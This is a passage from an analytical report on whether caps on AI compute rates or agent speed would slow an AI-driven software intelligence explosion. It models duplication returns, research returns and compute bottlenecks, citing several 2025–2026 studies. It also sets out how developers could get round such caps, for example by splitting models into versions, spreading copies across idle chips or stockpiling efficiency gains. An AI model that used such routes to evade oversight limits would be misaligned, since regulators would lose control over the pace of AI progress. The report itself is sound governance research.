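The table compares the fastest possible setups with those that Erdil infers from what customers seem willing to pay for speed. The numbers of copies are this report's own calculations.

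| Model on H100 chips | Economical speed, tokens per second | Copies on 1,000 chips | Maximum speed, tokens per second | Copies on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | 7,300 | 122 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | 4,600 | 215 | 71 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | 2,100 | 106 | 2 |

The maximum speeds assume that each group of chips serves only one copy, so a developer willing to go slightly slower could run many more. Doubling Llama's speed by serving fewer copies at once reduces the total number of copies about 350-fold, which at λ = 0.6 cuts research effort to about a seventeenth (own arithmetic). These figures are for models released by the end of 2024. Newer hardware raises the speeds, but Erdil found that each generation of Nvidia chips had added only about 25% at a given cost per token.

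Running a model faster takes more chip time per token but roughly the same number of operations, because chips spend most of the extra time waiting for memory and for other chips. The effect of a cap therefore depends on whether it counts the operations chips perform or the operations they could perform (their rated capacity). A cap that cut operations performed tenfold would leave most of a developer's chips idle, and the developer could spread its remaining copies across them to make each copy faster. If this doubled their speed, progress would slow by a factor of 3.0 instead of 4.0 (own arithmetic). Ten times as many chips per copy would probably less than double the speed, so the slowdown would fall between those figures. A cap on rated capacity would prevent this because idle chips would count too.

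A limit on each agent's speed can be weaker still. In one of Erdil's economical setups, the chips do only about 17% of their rated arithmetic, and he puts the practical maximum at 70%. Slower agents allow bigger batches, so the same chips could produce up to four times as many tokens. A developer whose agents had to run at a tenth of their speed could then run up to 40 times as many, and at λ = 0.6 progress would slow by a factor of only 1.1 instead of 2.5 (own arithmetic). This only works if no other rule limits total operations. Bigger batches also help less when agents keep long texts in view, as many research agents do. With most models, the chips then spend much of their time reading each agent's stored record of its text, and bigger batches don't reduce that work.

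Over a longer period, a speed limit also affects how a developer can use better software. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a conventional model's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size. If researchers halve a model's size without making it worse, each copy can run about 1.4 times as fast, and the same operations per second support about 1.4 times as many copies. At λ = 0.6, research effort then grows as A^0.8, and progress accelerates if the difficulty parameter β is below 0.8. A fixed limit on tokens per second for each agent would force developers to take the whole gain as extra copies, so effort would grow as A^0.6 and progress would accelerate only if β were below 0.6. If β were 0.7, for example, the limit would turn accelerating progress into slowing progress (own arithmetic). No fixed cap on total operations can do this. The limit would have to apply to tokens per second,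 because a limit on each copy's FLOP/s would still let smaller models think faster.

### Evidence for the duplication parameter

Most modellers assume a value for λ instead of measuring it. Forethought uses 0.6. Its simulations vary the product of λ and labour's share of progress between 0.15 and 0.6, which would put λ between 0.3 and 1.2 if labour's share stayed at one half (own arithmetic). Forethought considers this the least important of its four main parameters, but λ determines how much effect a rate cap has.

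METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also includes an exponent for diminishing returns to research labour, but applies it to people. METR, which measures AI capabilities, assumes that humans work more slowly than AI systems and so always limit the pace of research. In that model, the number of AI copies therefore has no separate effect.

A few recent experiments have measured what happens when more agents work on one problem. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work as an organisation, with one agent as chief executive hiring up to eight specialists. On long tasks, lines of code grew as the number of specialists to the power 0.41. The exponent was 0.66 on open-ended tasks, where many approaches can work, and 0.31 on tasks with a fixed specification or a single answer. AI research probably includes both kinds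 of work. Coordination took 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight.

These exponents are only rough guides to λ. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Zarov and colleagues leave the chief executive out of the count, which lowers the exponent. Output exactly proportional to the total number of agents would give an exponent of about 0.73 rather than 1. A separate estimate comes from their results on 12 benchmarks, where the organisations scored about as well as a single agent that produced the same number of tokens, in about a third of the calculated time. If nine agents were working throughout, λ would be about 0.5 (own arithmetic). But the organisations did not beat single agents on coding benchmarks.

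*AIRA_2* (2026) tested groups of agents on machine-learning problems and scored them by percentile rank. Four agents reached in 3 hours the score that one agent reached in 24. If that eightfold gain came from the extra agents alone, λ would be 1.5 (own arithmetic). But doubling the group to eight raised the 24-hour score only from 71.2 to 71.8, well within the margin of error, which suggests a λ near zero. Each agent also had its own chip for experiments, so the results reflect adding labour and experiment compute together.

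The same paper has evidence against the assumption that a few fast workers always beat many slow ones. With the same total chip time, eight agents that built on one another's solutions started slightly behind a single agent but were 7.5 percentile points ahead after 144 chip-hours. The paper's explanation is that a wider search kept the group from getting stuck on a mediocre approach.

In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents did no better than one on nanochat-autoresearch, the task closest to AI research, but they did better on the other three tasks, by 21% in one case. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared their findings and had specialised roles wrote GPU code with 1.9% to 27.5% lower latency than code from agents working independently. Better organisation of this kind could raise λ during an intelligence explosion, and a cap on total operations would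 then slow progress more.

None of these experiments comes close to the hundreds of thousands of copies in the takeoff models. The table shows how much the result depends on the exponent, using values from *Avalon-M1* and Forethought. The slowdowns were calculated for this report.

| λ | Total computation cut tenfold, fewer copies | Agent speed cut tenfold, more copies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 (fixed tasks) | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 |
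| 0.41 (all tasks) | 2.6 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 0.6 (Forethought) | 4.0 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 0.66 (open-ended tasks) | 4.6 | 2.2 | 10 |

Limiting each agent's speed slows progress more than cutting total computation by the same factor if λ is below one half, and less if λ is above one half. Applying both limits slows progress by a factor of ten in every row, so a regulator who doesn't know λ has a good reason to combine them.

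Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, doubts that any constant exponent would hold for very large numbers of researchers. With a constant λ above zero, enough copies can make progress arbitrarily fast. He argues that a field can productively use only a limited amount of research labour at any moment, and that this ceiling rises only as people or AI systems find better ways to divide and combine work. If a developer already had more copies than it could use, losing nine-tenths of them might slow its progress very little. Capping the copies at a tenth of their speed would then slow progress nearly tenfold, since extra copies could not make up for the lost speed. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how quickly the ceiling rises. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and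 comparing their progress over a fixed period.

### Caps that apply to each system

A cap on each AI system could have any of these effects, depending on how the law defines a system. Suppose the law limits each system to a tenth of its present operations per second, and λ is 0.6.

If every running copy counts as a system, the developer can run ten times as many copies at a tenth of the speed, and progress slows by a factor of 2.5. The developer could also switch to a smaller model that fits under the limit at full speed. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, if applied to single copies, would not restrict a model like the original GPT-4 running at human speed.

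The law could instead treat all copies with the same weights as one system. Every agent in the *Avalon-M1* organisation runs on the same weights and differs only in its instructions and what it has read, so the whole organisation would share one allowance. But a developer could train ten slightly different versions of its model and run a tenth of its AI researchers on each. If the versions could exchange results freely, the developer could keep all its copies at full speed and progress would hardly slow.

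A definition based on information exchange, like Aguirre's, blocks that response. To get ten allowances, the developer would have to split its researchers into ten groups that learn nothing from one another. Each group would have a tenth of the copies and would progress at about a quarter of the speed, much as if the cap applied to the developer's total. Ten groups would help somewhat, because the developer could pick the best result. In *AIRA_2*, eight agents that shared nothing improved quickly at first but levelled off at the score a single agent eventually reached.

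The slowdown would be smaller if the law let human editors pass findings between groups without merging the groups into one system. With perfect sharing, ten groups would work as well as the original workforce, and the cap would not slow research. The effect of such a rule therefore lies between no slowdown and a factor of about four, depending on how much of each group's work the editors can pass on and how quickly.

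## Whether AI-driven software progress would accelerate

A fixed cap doesn't change the returns to software research (r). It slows an intelligence explosion if r is above 1, and progress that would have slowed anyway if r is below 1. A government therefore needs an estimate of r to know what it would gain from a cap.

Automated research could still be dangerous if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works through a case in which the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. At r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in under a year, which Forethought compares, very roughly, to a year of AI progress from all sources at the time, including better chips and higher spending. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8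 days.

The table below repeats the earlier example with a wider range of r, keeping λ at 0.6 and efficiency at first doubling about every four weeks. All the times are this report's own calculations.

| r | Years to a thousandfold gain, no cap | With a tenfold rate cap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 24 | 97 |
| 0.83 | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| 1.07 | 0.69 | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| 1.89 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.96 |

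Raising r from 0.83 to 1.2 changes the uncapped time by a factor of 2.2, while the cap changes it by a factor of 4. The times don't jump at r = 1, because a slight acceleration or deceleration has little effect over ten doublings. The effect is greater for larger gains. Without a cap, a millionfold gain takes 4.1 years at r = 0.83 and 0.85 years at r = 1.2. Progress is much slower when r is far below 1. At r = 0.45, the bottom of one published range, even a thousandfold gain takes 24 years without a cap.

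### Estimating r from growth rates

Nobody can yet observe r for automated researchers, so the estimates come from past research by people. In the equation for software progress, the percentage growth rate of efficiency is δ × L^λ × A^(−β). Suppose that efficiency has grown at a steady rate g_A for some years while research labour grew at a steady rate g_L. The extra labour pushes the growth rate of efficiency up in proportion to λ × g_L, and the harder problems pull it down in proportion to β × g_A. Growth stays steady only if the two cancel, which gives:

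r = λ / β = g_A / g_L

r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. If a field's workforce doubled every year and its efficiency doubled every nine months, r would be about 1.33. Forethought's August 2025 paper counts cumulative input, so 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people. Under steady exponential growth, cumulative and current input grow at the same rate, so r is the same with either measure.

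In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) apply this to the United States economy. Between 1948 and 2014, total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so r was about 0.27. A statistical model of the same data that also allows for random shocks to productivity gives about 0.25. If AI research had returns that low, software progress would fade quickly after automation.

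The same data leave λ almost unknown. Productivity and the number of researchers rose together so closely that the 67 yearly observations hold about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent ones would. The best fit puts λ at 1.33 with a standard error of 0.82. Within one standard error, a tenfold cut in researchers could slow progress by anything from 3-fold to 140-fold (own arithmetic). The data don't rule out λ = 0, which would mean the number of researchers had no effect. A regulator with a good estimate of r could therefore know whether progress would accelerate but not what effect a cap would have.

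### Estimates for software

The most detailed record of software progress comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the work of Erdil and colleagues, explains why. Stockfish's developers estimate how many Elo rating points each update adds, and they also know how many points the program gains from extra computing time, so each update's gain can be converted into an equivalent amount of computing time. By their conversion, about 99 points equal a doubling of efficiency (own arithmetic). Erdil and colleagues measure research input by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes, and they estimate r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

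Epoch AI gives this chess estimate the most weight because the data are much better than for other software. But chess programming is a narrow field, so the result may not carry over to AI research. The estimate also measures input by the number of tests, which differs from what r is supposed to capture. Tests use computation, so their number depends on the available machines as well as the developers' effort.

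For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years, and they measured research input by the number of people publishing. Their central estimates, as Forethought reports them, were 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming, a method of optimisation. None of the four is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI adds that two of the estimates use the wrong kind of efficiency for the feedback loop. The vision data measure the computation needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning data measure the number of examples a model needs, but an automated workforce grows when each copy needs less computation to run.

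Forethought's March 2025 report raises these figures for two reasons. Gains from better training methods combine with gains from improvements made after training, and many advances give a model new abilities that efficiency measurements leave out. Each might double r, so the report's best guess is that r is between 1 and 4 under past conditions, in which researchers had more computing power every year. With hardware fixed, it lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2.

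The August 2025 paper makes similar corrections one at a time.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements after training, such as fine-tuning and better prompts | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to invent methods for | 1.7 |
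| Returns worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The last figure, 1.2, is the central value in Forethought's simulations, which use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the probability of acceleration at about 60%. The starting point is a measurement, but most of the later steps rest on judgement. The step from 3 to 1.7, for example, comes from a single comparison. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months, but OpenAI found a doubling every 16 months when it measured at one fixed level of performance. Leaving out the step that doubles the value for more capable models would lower the final value to about 0.6 (own arithmetic). The 1.2 also accounts for fixed experiment compute, which a plain ratio of growth rates does not.

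Ho and Whitfill (2025) returned to the plain ratio, measuring research input by the number of papers published in each field. They estimated the ratio at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. These figures do not include a correction for experiment compute, which would lower both.

The most recent estimate is by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, he divides the logarithm of annual efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of annual staff growth at leading AI companies (about 2.4-fold). The result is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

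His result depends heavily on how he measures research input. He reports, but doesn't use, a figure for the whole sector, where research and engineering staff grew by only about 23% a year. Dividing by that rate would give r = 4.4. If research input includes experiment compute, which has grown faster than staff, r falls to 0.80 (both values of r are this report's calculations). A leading company has no doubt relied on published ideas from outside its staff, which supports using a slower-growing measure of input, and so a higher r. It is unclear how much of the company's progress came from those ideas.

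The growth of efficiency is just as uncertain. Half of Tadepalli's 0.92 comes from one estimate of how fast the computation needed to run a model at a given level of performance has fallen. The rest comes from three estimates of training efficiency, one of which is only 0.09 a year because it leaves out improvements whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. If efficiency under fixed hardware grew only that fast, r would be about 0.1 (own arithmetic). That is probably too pessimistic, since a developer with a large fixed stock of chips could still discover methods that help at its present scale. But past researchers kept getting bigger machines, and some of what they found may have depended on that. Forethought's step from 3 to 1.7 concerns the same problem.

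| Source | Software studied | Measure of research input | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Stockfish chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Published papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Published papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Several fields, adjusted upwards | Mostly numbers of researchers | none | 1 to 4; 0.5 to 2 with fixed hardware |
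| Forethought, August 2025 | Computer vision, with five adjustments | Number of researchers | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | Staff of AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Some of these ranges are statistical intervals and others are judgements, so a narrower range isn't necessarily more reliable. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and that estimate is based on an average rate of progress and a count of papers. The estimates also share data and methods, so they aren't six independent findings. They make acceleration plausible but don't establish it. Epoch AI likewise concluded that its evidence for a runaway process driven by software alone was not strong.

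### A model with two conditions

All of these estimates treat a better AI system as equivalent to a larger number of copies. Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. He tracks both through a general level of AI technology, written here as T:

dT/dt = δ × R^λ × T^(1−β)

A = c × T^η

h = T^(−μ)

R is total research output, and h is the share of tasks that only people can do. As technology advances, efficiency A rises at a pace set by η (eta), and h shrinks at a pace set by μ (mu). The constant c sets the starting efficiency.

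Research output combines AI labour, C × A, with the labour of P human researchers:

R = [(1−h)^(1/ε) × (C×A)^((ε−1)/ε) + h^(1/ε) × P^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

The number ε (epsilon) is between 0 and 1 and describes how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. At 0, extra work can't make up for a shortage at all. Nobody has measured ε for AI research, and Tadepalli takes his central value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy. The formula holds while AI has more labour for each of its tasks than people have for each of theirs. Otherwise, people also work on tasks that AI can do, and R is P + C × A.

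Tasks that only people can do limit research output to P × h^(−1/(1−ε)), however much AI labour there is. If only people can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises output to about 6 times what people would achieve alone. If people are needed for a tenth of the tasks, the increase is about 370-fold, and for a hundredth, about 130,000-fold (own arithmetic). More capable AI raises this limit by reducing the share of tasks that need people, and more efficient AI provides the labour needed to approach it.

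Progress keeps accelerating only if two ratios both exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λ × η / β

capability returns = λ × μ / ((1−ε) × β)

The efficiency returns correspond to r in the simpler model. If they are below 1, AI can do more and more tasks, but the AI workforce doesn't grow fast enough to overcome the rising difficulty of the research. If the capability returns are below 1, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks that still require humans slow progress.

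Neither ratio contains the amount of inference compute, C, so a fixed rate cap can't stop acceleration in this model. How much the cap slows progress in the long run depends on which ratio is lower. If the efficiency returns are lower, research output ends up proportional to C × A, and the cap slows progress by the full k^λ. If the capability returns are lower, output approaches the ceiling set by human tasks, which doesn't depend on C, so a fixed cap slows progress less and less as efficiency improves, until it has almost no effect. The efficiency returns were lower in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations.

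To estimate the capability returns, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. He estimates how working hours divide between short and long tasks from 96 tasks that METR timed people doing. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people were still doing.

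METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which wouldn't grow in a software-only explosion. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The central value is far above 1 but rests on little evidence. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and those 15 determine the estimate of how much work lies in long tasks. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much AI research lacks. If difficulty depends on vagueness as well as length, a longer horizon leads to less automation than the model assumes.

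Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence and the data are too noisy for a precise probability. The growth rate of efficiency alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

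The model leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. It represents AI that outperforms the best people at choosing what to research only as a gain in efficiency on that task, while other forecasts of rapid takeoff rely on that ability. Because people always keep some tasks in the model, he considers it unsuitable for a world in which AI research is fully automated. This limits its use for judging a rate cap, since a cap has the most effect on a fully automated research loop.

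### Limiting efficiency growth instead of FLOP/s

Because the efficiency condition is the closest to failing, Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI should target efficiency. He proposes capping efficiency returns at 1, so that each doubling of cumulative research yields at most one doubling of efficiency. In his model, this would rule out an explosion however fast capability improved. At his central estimate, the cap would lower returns by only about 6%.

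A cap on FLOP/s changes C but not r. Tadepalli's limit changes r instead, which is why such a small cut can change the kind of growth when a hundredfold cut in FLOP/s can't. Tadepalli's limit also differs from an output cap, which doesn't restrict improvements to the software itself.

Ruling out an explosion in this sense adds very little time, however. In the example with full automation and λ = 0.6, a thousandfold gain takes 0.69 years at r = 1.07. Lowering r to 1 extends that to 0.79 years, about five weeks longer. A tenfold rate cap at r = 1.07 extends it to 2.7 years, even though progress still accelerates (own arithmetic). Steady growth is already very fast once automated researchers have made progress eight times as fast. Tadepalli's definition of an explosion concerns the long run, but a government is likely to care about the next few years as well.

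The 6% figure also depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency returns. If the true returns were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill found for language models, a regulator would have to lower them by 47%. If they were 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's interval, the cut would be 60% (own arithmetic). His estimates of efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten between sources, so a regulator couldn't be confident that a small reduction was enough.

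Tadepalli doesn't explain how a government would enforce the limit. An inspector would have to measure efficiency, as under an output cap, and also add up all the research effort that went into improving it, including the work of automated researchers. If a team found an improvement larger than the rule allowed, the company would presumably have to delay using it. The company could accumulate such improvements and use them all as soon as the limit ended.

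Forethought's March report suggests limiting the pace of progress itself. Companies would commit not to develop systems that push software progress above some threshold, such as five times its recent pace, unless they had specific precautions in place. If growth in the example stayed at five times the old rate, a thousandfold gain would take 1.26 years (own arithmetic). That is longer than under Tadepalli's limit, because the threshold restrains the immediate speedup from automation as well as any later acceleration, but less than half as long as under a tenfold rate cap. The report also considers having governments aim for constant exponential growth by tightening restrictions when progress speeds up and relaxing them when it slows. In practice, a rate cap that a regulator kept adjusting could have much the same effect.

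### How much AI research already depends on AI labour

A rate cap slows research less while people still do much of the work. In the earlier example based on Tadepalli's model, the chips supply a thousand researchers' worth of labour for every human researcher, and a tenfold cap slows progress by a factor of 1.9 when a tenth of the tasks still need people. The same cap slows progress by only about 4% if half the tasks need people, and by a factor of 3.9 if a hundredth do (own arithmetic).

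The effect is larger if AI labour is scarce. If the chips supply only ten researchers' worth of labour for each person, the same cap slows half-automated research by a factor of 1.6 (own arithmetic). To predict the immediate effect of a cap, a regulator would need to know which tasks still depend on people and how much spare AI labour developers have.

AI companies publish some evidence on the first question. Favaro and Wright (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, sorted Anthropic's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

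The rise is steep, but 26% can't be used as the automated share in Tadepalli's model. Claude leads this work under human supervision, so some of it may still have to wait for a person. Claude may also help a great deal with work it doesn't lead. Weighting tasks by staff time is also a problem, because staff spend less time on whatever AI takes over. Tadepalli wanted to use the underlying data, but Anthropic published only totals, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings.

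Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that AI speeds up their own research. Developers publish different statistics, however, and researchers haven't agreed on which ones would show how close the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is to sustaining itself. For instance, an employee who finishes code twice as fast doesn't necessarily help the company discover better methods twice as fast, because the result may just be a longer queue for experiments.

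Cunningham and colleagues (2026) try to connect such measurements in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether the feedback from AI to AI research is strong enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration. They use this phrase instead of "recursive self-improvement", which can mean any such feedback or only feedback strong enough to make growth accelerate. Their model breaks the feedback loop into links, and they estimate the strength of each. In a METR research note, two of them write that the least certain link is how much algorithmic progress would speed up as models become more capable. A rate cap acts on this same link.

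The note lists several reasons why an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data, training compute, experiments and inference compute. Under a rate cap, the shortage of inference compute would be deliberate. The two researchers find no overwhelming evidence for any of these obstacles, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They describe their parameter values as a loose first draft and ask laboratories to release more data.

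An AI laboratory could measure directly how much less inference slows software progress. It could give randomly chosen research teams a tenth of their usual AI inference for a few months, leave their experiment budgets unchanged, and compare how much they and the other teams improve the company's models. The result would apply only to the current division of work between people and AI, because the same cut might hardly slow the teams today but slow them almost fourfold once AI could do 99% of their tasks.

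## Experiments, training and the movement of compute between uses

An automated researcher usually has to train a model to test an idea for training language models better. These experiments also need chips, and a cap on inference alone lets those chips keep running. How much the cap slows research therefore depends on how well experiments can make up for the loss of automated researchers.

### Two inputs to research

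Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. Applied to AI research, it combines experiment compute K and research labour L into one quantity of research effort, F, which replaces L in the equation for software progress:

F = [α × K^ρ + (1−α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

dA/dt = δ × F^λ × A^(1−β)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and describes how much experiments matter relative to labour. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute. Doubling both inputs doubles F, whatever σ is.

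If σ is near 0, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, much as a taxi firm needs a driver for each car. A developer that already has more automated researchers than its experiments can occupy loses nothing when a cap removes the surplus. For any σ below 1, extra labour helps, but research effort can't rise above a ceiling while K is fixed. The closer a developer is to that ceiling, the less a cut in labour reduces its research effort.

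At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α). There is no ceiling, and a k-fold cut in labour slows progress by a factor of k^(λ(1−α)) at any level of labour. If σ is above 1, enough labour can replace experiments entirely, and as labour grows, the slowdown from an inference-only cap approaches k^λ, as in the model with labour alone.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses the formula with equal weights and takes F to be the pace of software progress, which amounts to setting λ to 1. With ρ = −0.2 (σ of about 0.83), even unlimited labour makes progress only about 30 times as fast as at the start.

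Suppose that automation has raised labour to 100 times its starting level, which makes progress 6.0 times as fast as at the start. A cap that cuts labour tenfold lowers this to 2.8 times, slowing progress by a factor of 2.2. If labour is 10,000 times its starting level, the same cut lowers the pace from about 15 to 10 times the starting pace, a factor of 1.5. With λ = 0.6, the factors are 1.6 and 1.3 (own arithmetic).

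At σ = 1, the size of the slowdown depends on the weight given to experiments. With equal weights and λ = 0.6, a tenfold cut in inference slows progress by a factor of 2.0. The simulations in which Forethought attributes half of software progress to experiments imply the same factor. If experiments have two-thirds of the weight, the factor is about 1.6 (own arithmetic).

A cap that cuts all research compute by a factor of k reduces both K and L by that factor, so F also falls by a factor of k. Progress then slows by the full factor of k^λ, whatever the values of σ and the weights. With λ = 0.6 and a tenfold cut, progress again slows by a factor of about 4.

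The table uses the earlier example, with λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and efficiency initially doubling about every four weeks. The two inputs have equal weight, experiment compute stays fixed unless the cap covers it, and labour starts at 100 times Davidson's starting level. All the times are this report's own calculations.

| σ | Years to a thousandfold gain, no cap | Tenfold cap on research inference only | Tenfold cap on all research compute |
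|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 28 |
| 0.83 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 2.58 | 0.59 | 2.2 | 2.4 |

Without a cap, progress accelerates only in the bottom row, which is also where the inference-only cap lengthens the process most, by a factor of almost 4. In the second row, software progress slows down even without a cap, and the cap adds only a quarter to the time. A government that fears a rapid explosion because it thinks labour can replace experiments therefore has good reason to expect an inference cap to work. If experiments are the bottleneck, an explosion is less likely and the inference cap slows progress less.

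Using the same starting pace for every row understates the times in the rows with low σ. At σ = 0.83 and λ = 0.6, a hundredfold increase in labour would make research only 2.9 times as fast, but the example assumes eight times. Starting from the slower pace would make every time in the σ = 0.83 row 2.7 times as long (own arithmetic).

The bottom row also shows a small exception to the rule that a fixed cap can't change whether progress accelerates. Under the inference-only cap, labour falls far enough for experiments to matter again, so progress slows slightly at first, then starts to accelerate once software is about 1.4 times as efficient (own arithmetic).

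### Evidence from AI companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* from the way AI companies respond to prices. If a company keeps its costs as low as it can, it buys more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. The easier it is to replace one with the other, the more strongly the company responds:

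ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted this equation to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that AI systems did none of the research labour in those years.

The result was σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34). When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee (own arithmetic). They spent a growing share of their money on compute even as it got cheaper, which suggests they could easily use it in place of people.

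But researchers may learn little about how a method works in a very large model by testing it on a tiny one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried another version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. They define this as research compute divided by the compute for a frontier training run, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller models. If an experiment at a thousandth of frontier scale is informative enough, a developer can run a thousand of them with the compute for one full run.

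In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all. The same spending history leads to opposite conclusions because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Companies that keep spending more on something as its price rises probably have no good substitute for it.

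The data are too weak to choose between the versions with confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's final training runs took a tenth of its research compute in 2024. The rest would then be nine times training compute, not a third of it, though the two sources may separate training from research differently. Using the wrong ratio would bias σ only if the true ratio varied.

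The finding that labour and compute are easy substitutes is also the less stable of the two. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. The estimates for near-frontier experiments stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every check. Whitfill and Wu also point out that adding the size of training runs to the equation changed σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right input. This favours the near-frontier version, but the assumed constant ratio counts against it. Both later joined Cunningham and colleagues, who call the evidence on substitution inconclusive.

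In the near-frontier version, the effect of a cap depends on whether developers keep enlarging their models. If a rule cuts a developer's research compute to a tenth but does not restrict training runs, the developer can run only a tenth as many near-frontier experiments. If it then shrinks its largest training run to a tenth of the size, it can run as many as before. It gives up scale but can keep finding better methods for smaller models.

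On the limited data available, Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they don't know whether that condition holds. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and automated researchers might learn to do it better. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, however, much of the measured gain in software efficiency may come from a handful of innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. A developer with a fixed supply of chips can't get that part of the gain by adding researchers.

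### Returns when experiments are fixed

The uncorrected estimates of r treat research effort as a single input that grows with the automated workforce. If experiment compute stays fixed and σ = 1, only the labour part of research effort grows, and the condition for acceleration becomes:

(1−α) × λ/β > 1

Ho and Whitfill estimated α, the weight on experiments, from OpenAI's spending in 2024, which included about $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute. Compute's share of those two costs is 59%. It rises to about 75% if the estimate counts only research staff and includes their equity and a broader range of research costs. Ho and Whitfill settled on two-thirds, which divides their estimates of r by three, from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Forethought's central value of 1.2 assumes a weight of one half, and using two-thirds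 instead would lower it to 0.8 (own arithmetic).

The correction applies only if σ is 1. If σ is above 1, experiments matter less as labour grows, and the condition returns to r > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so lasting acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, since it would let a fixed staff of human researchers produce an explosion without AI.

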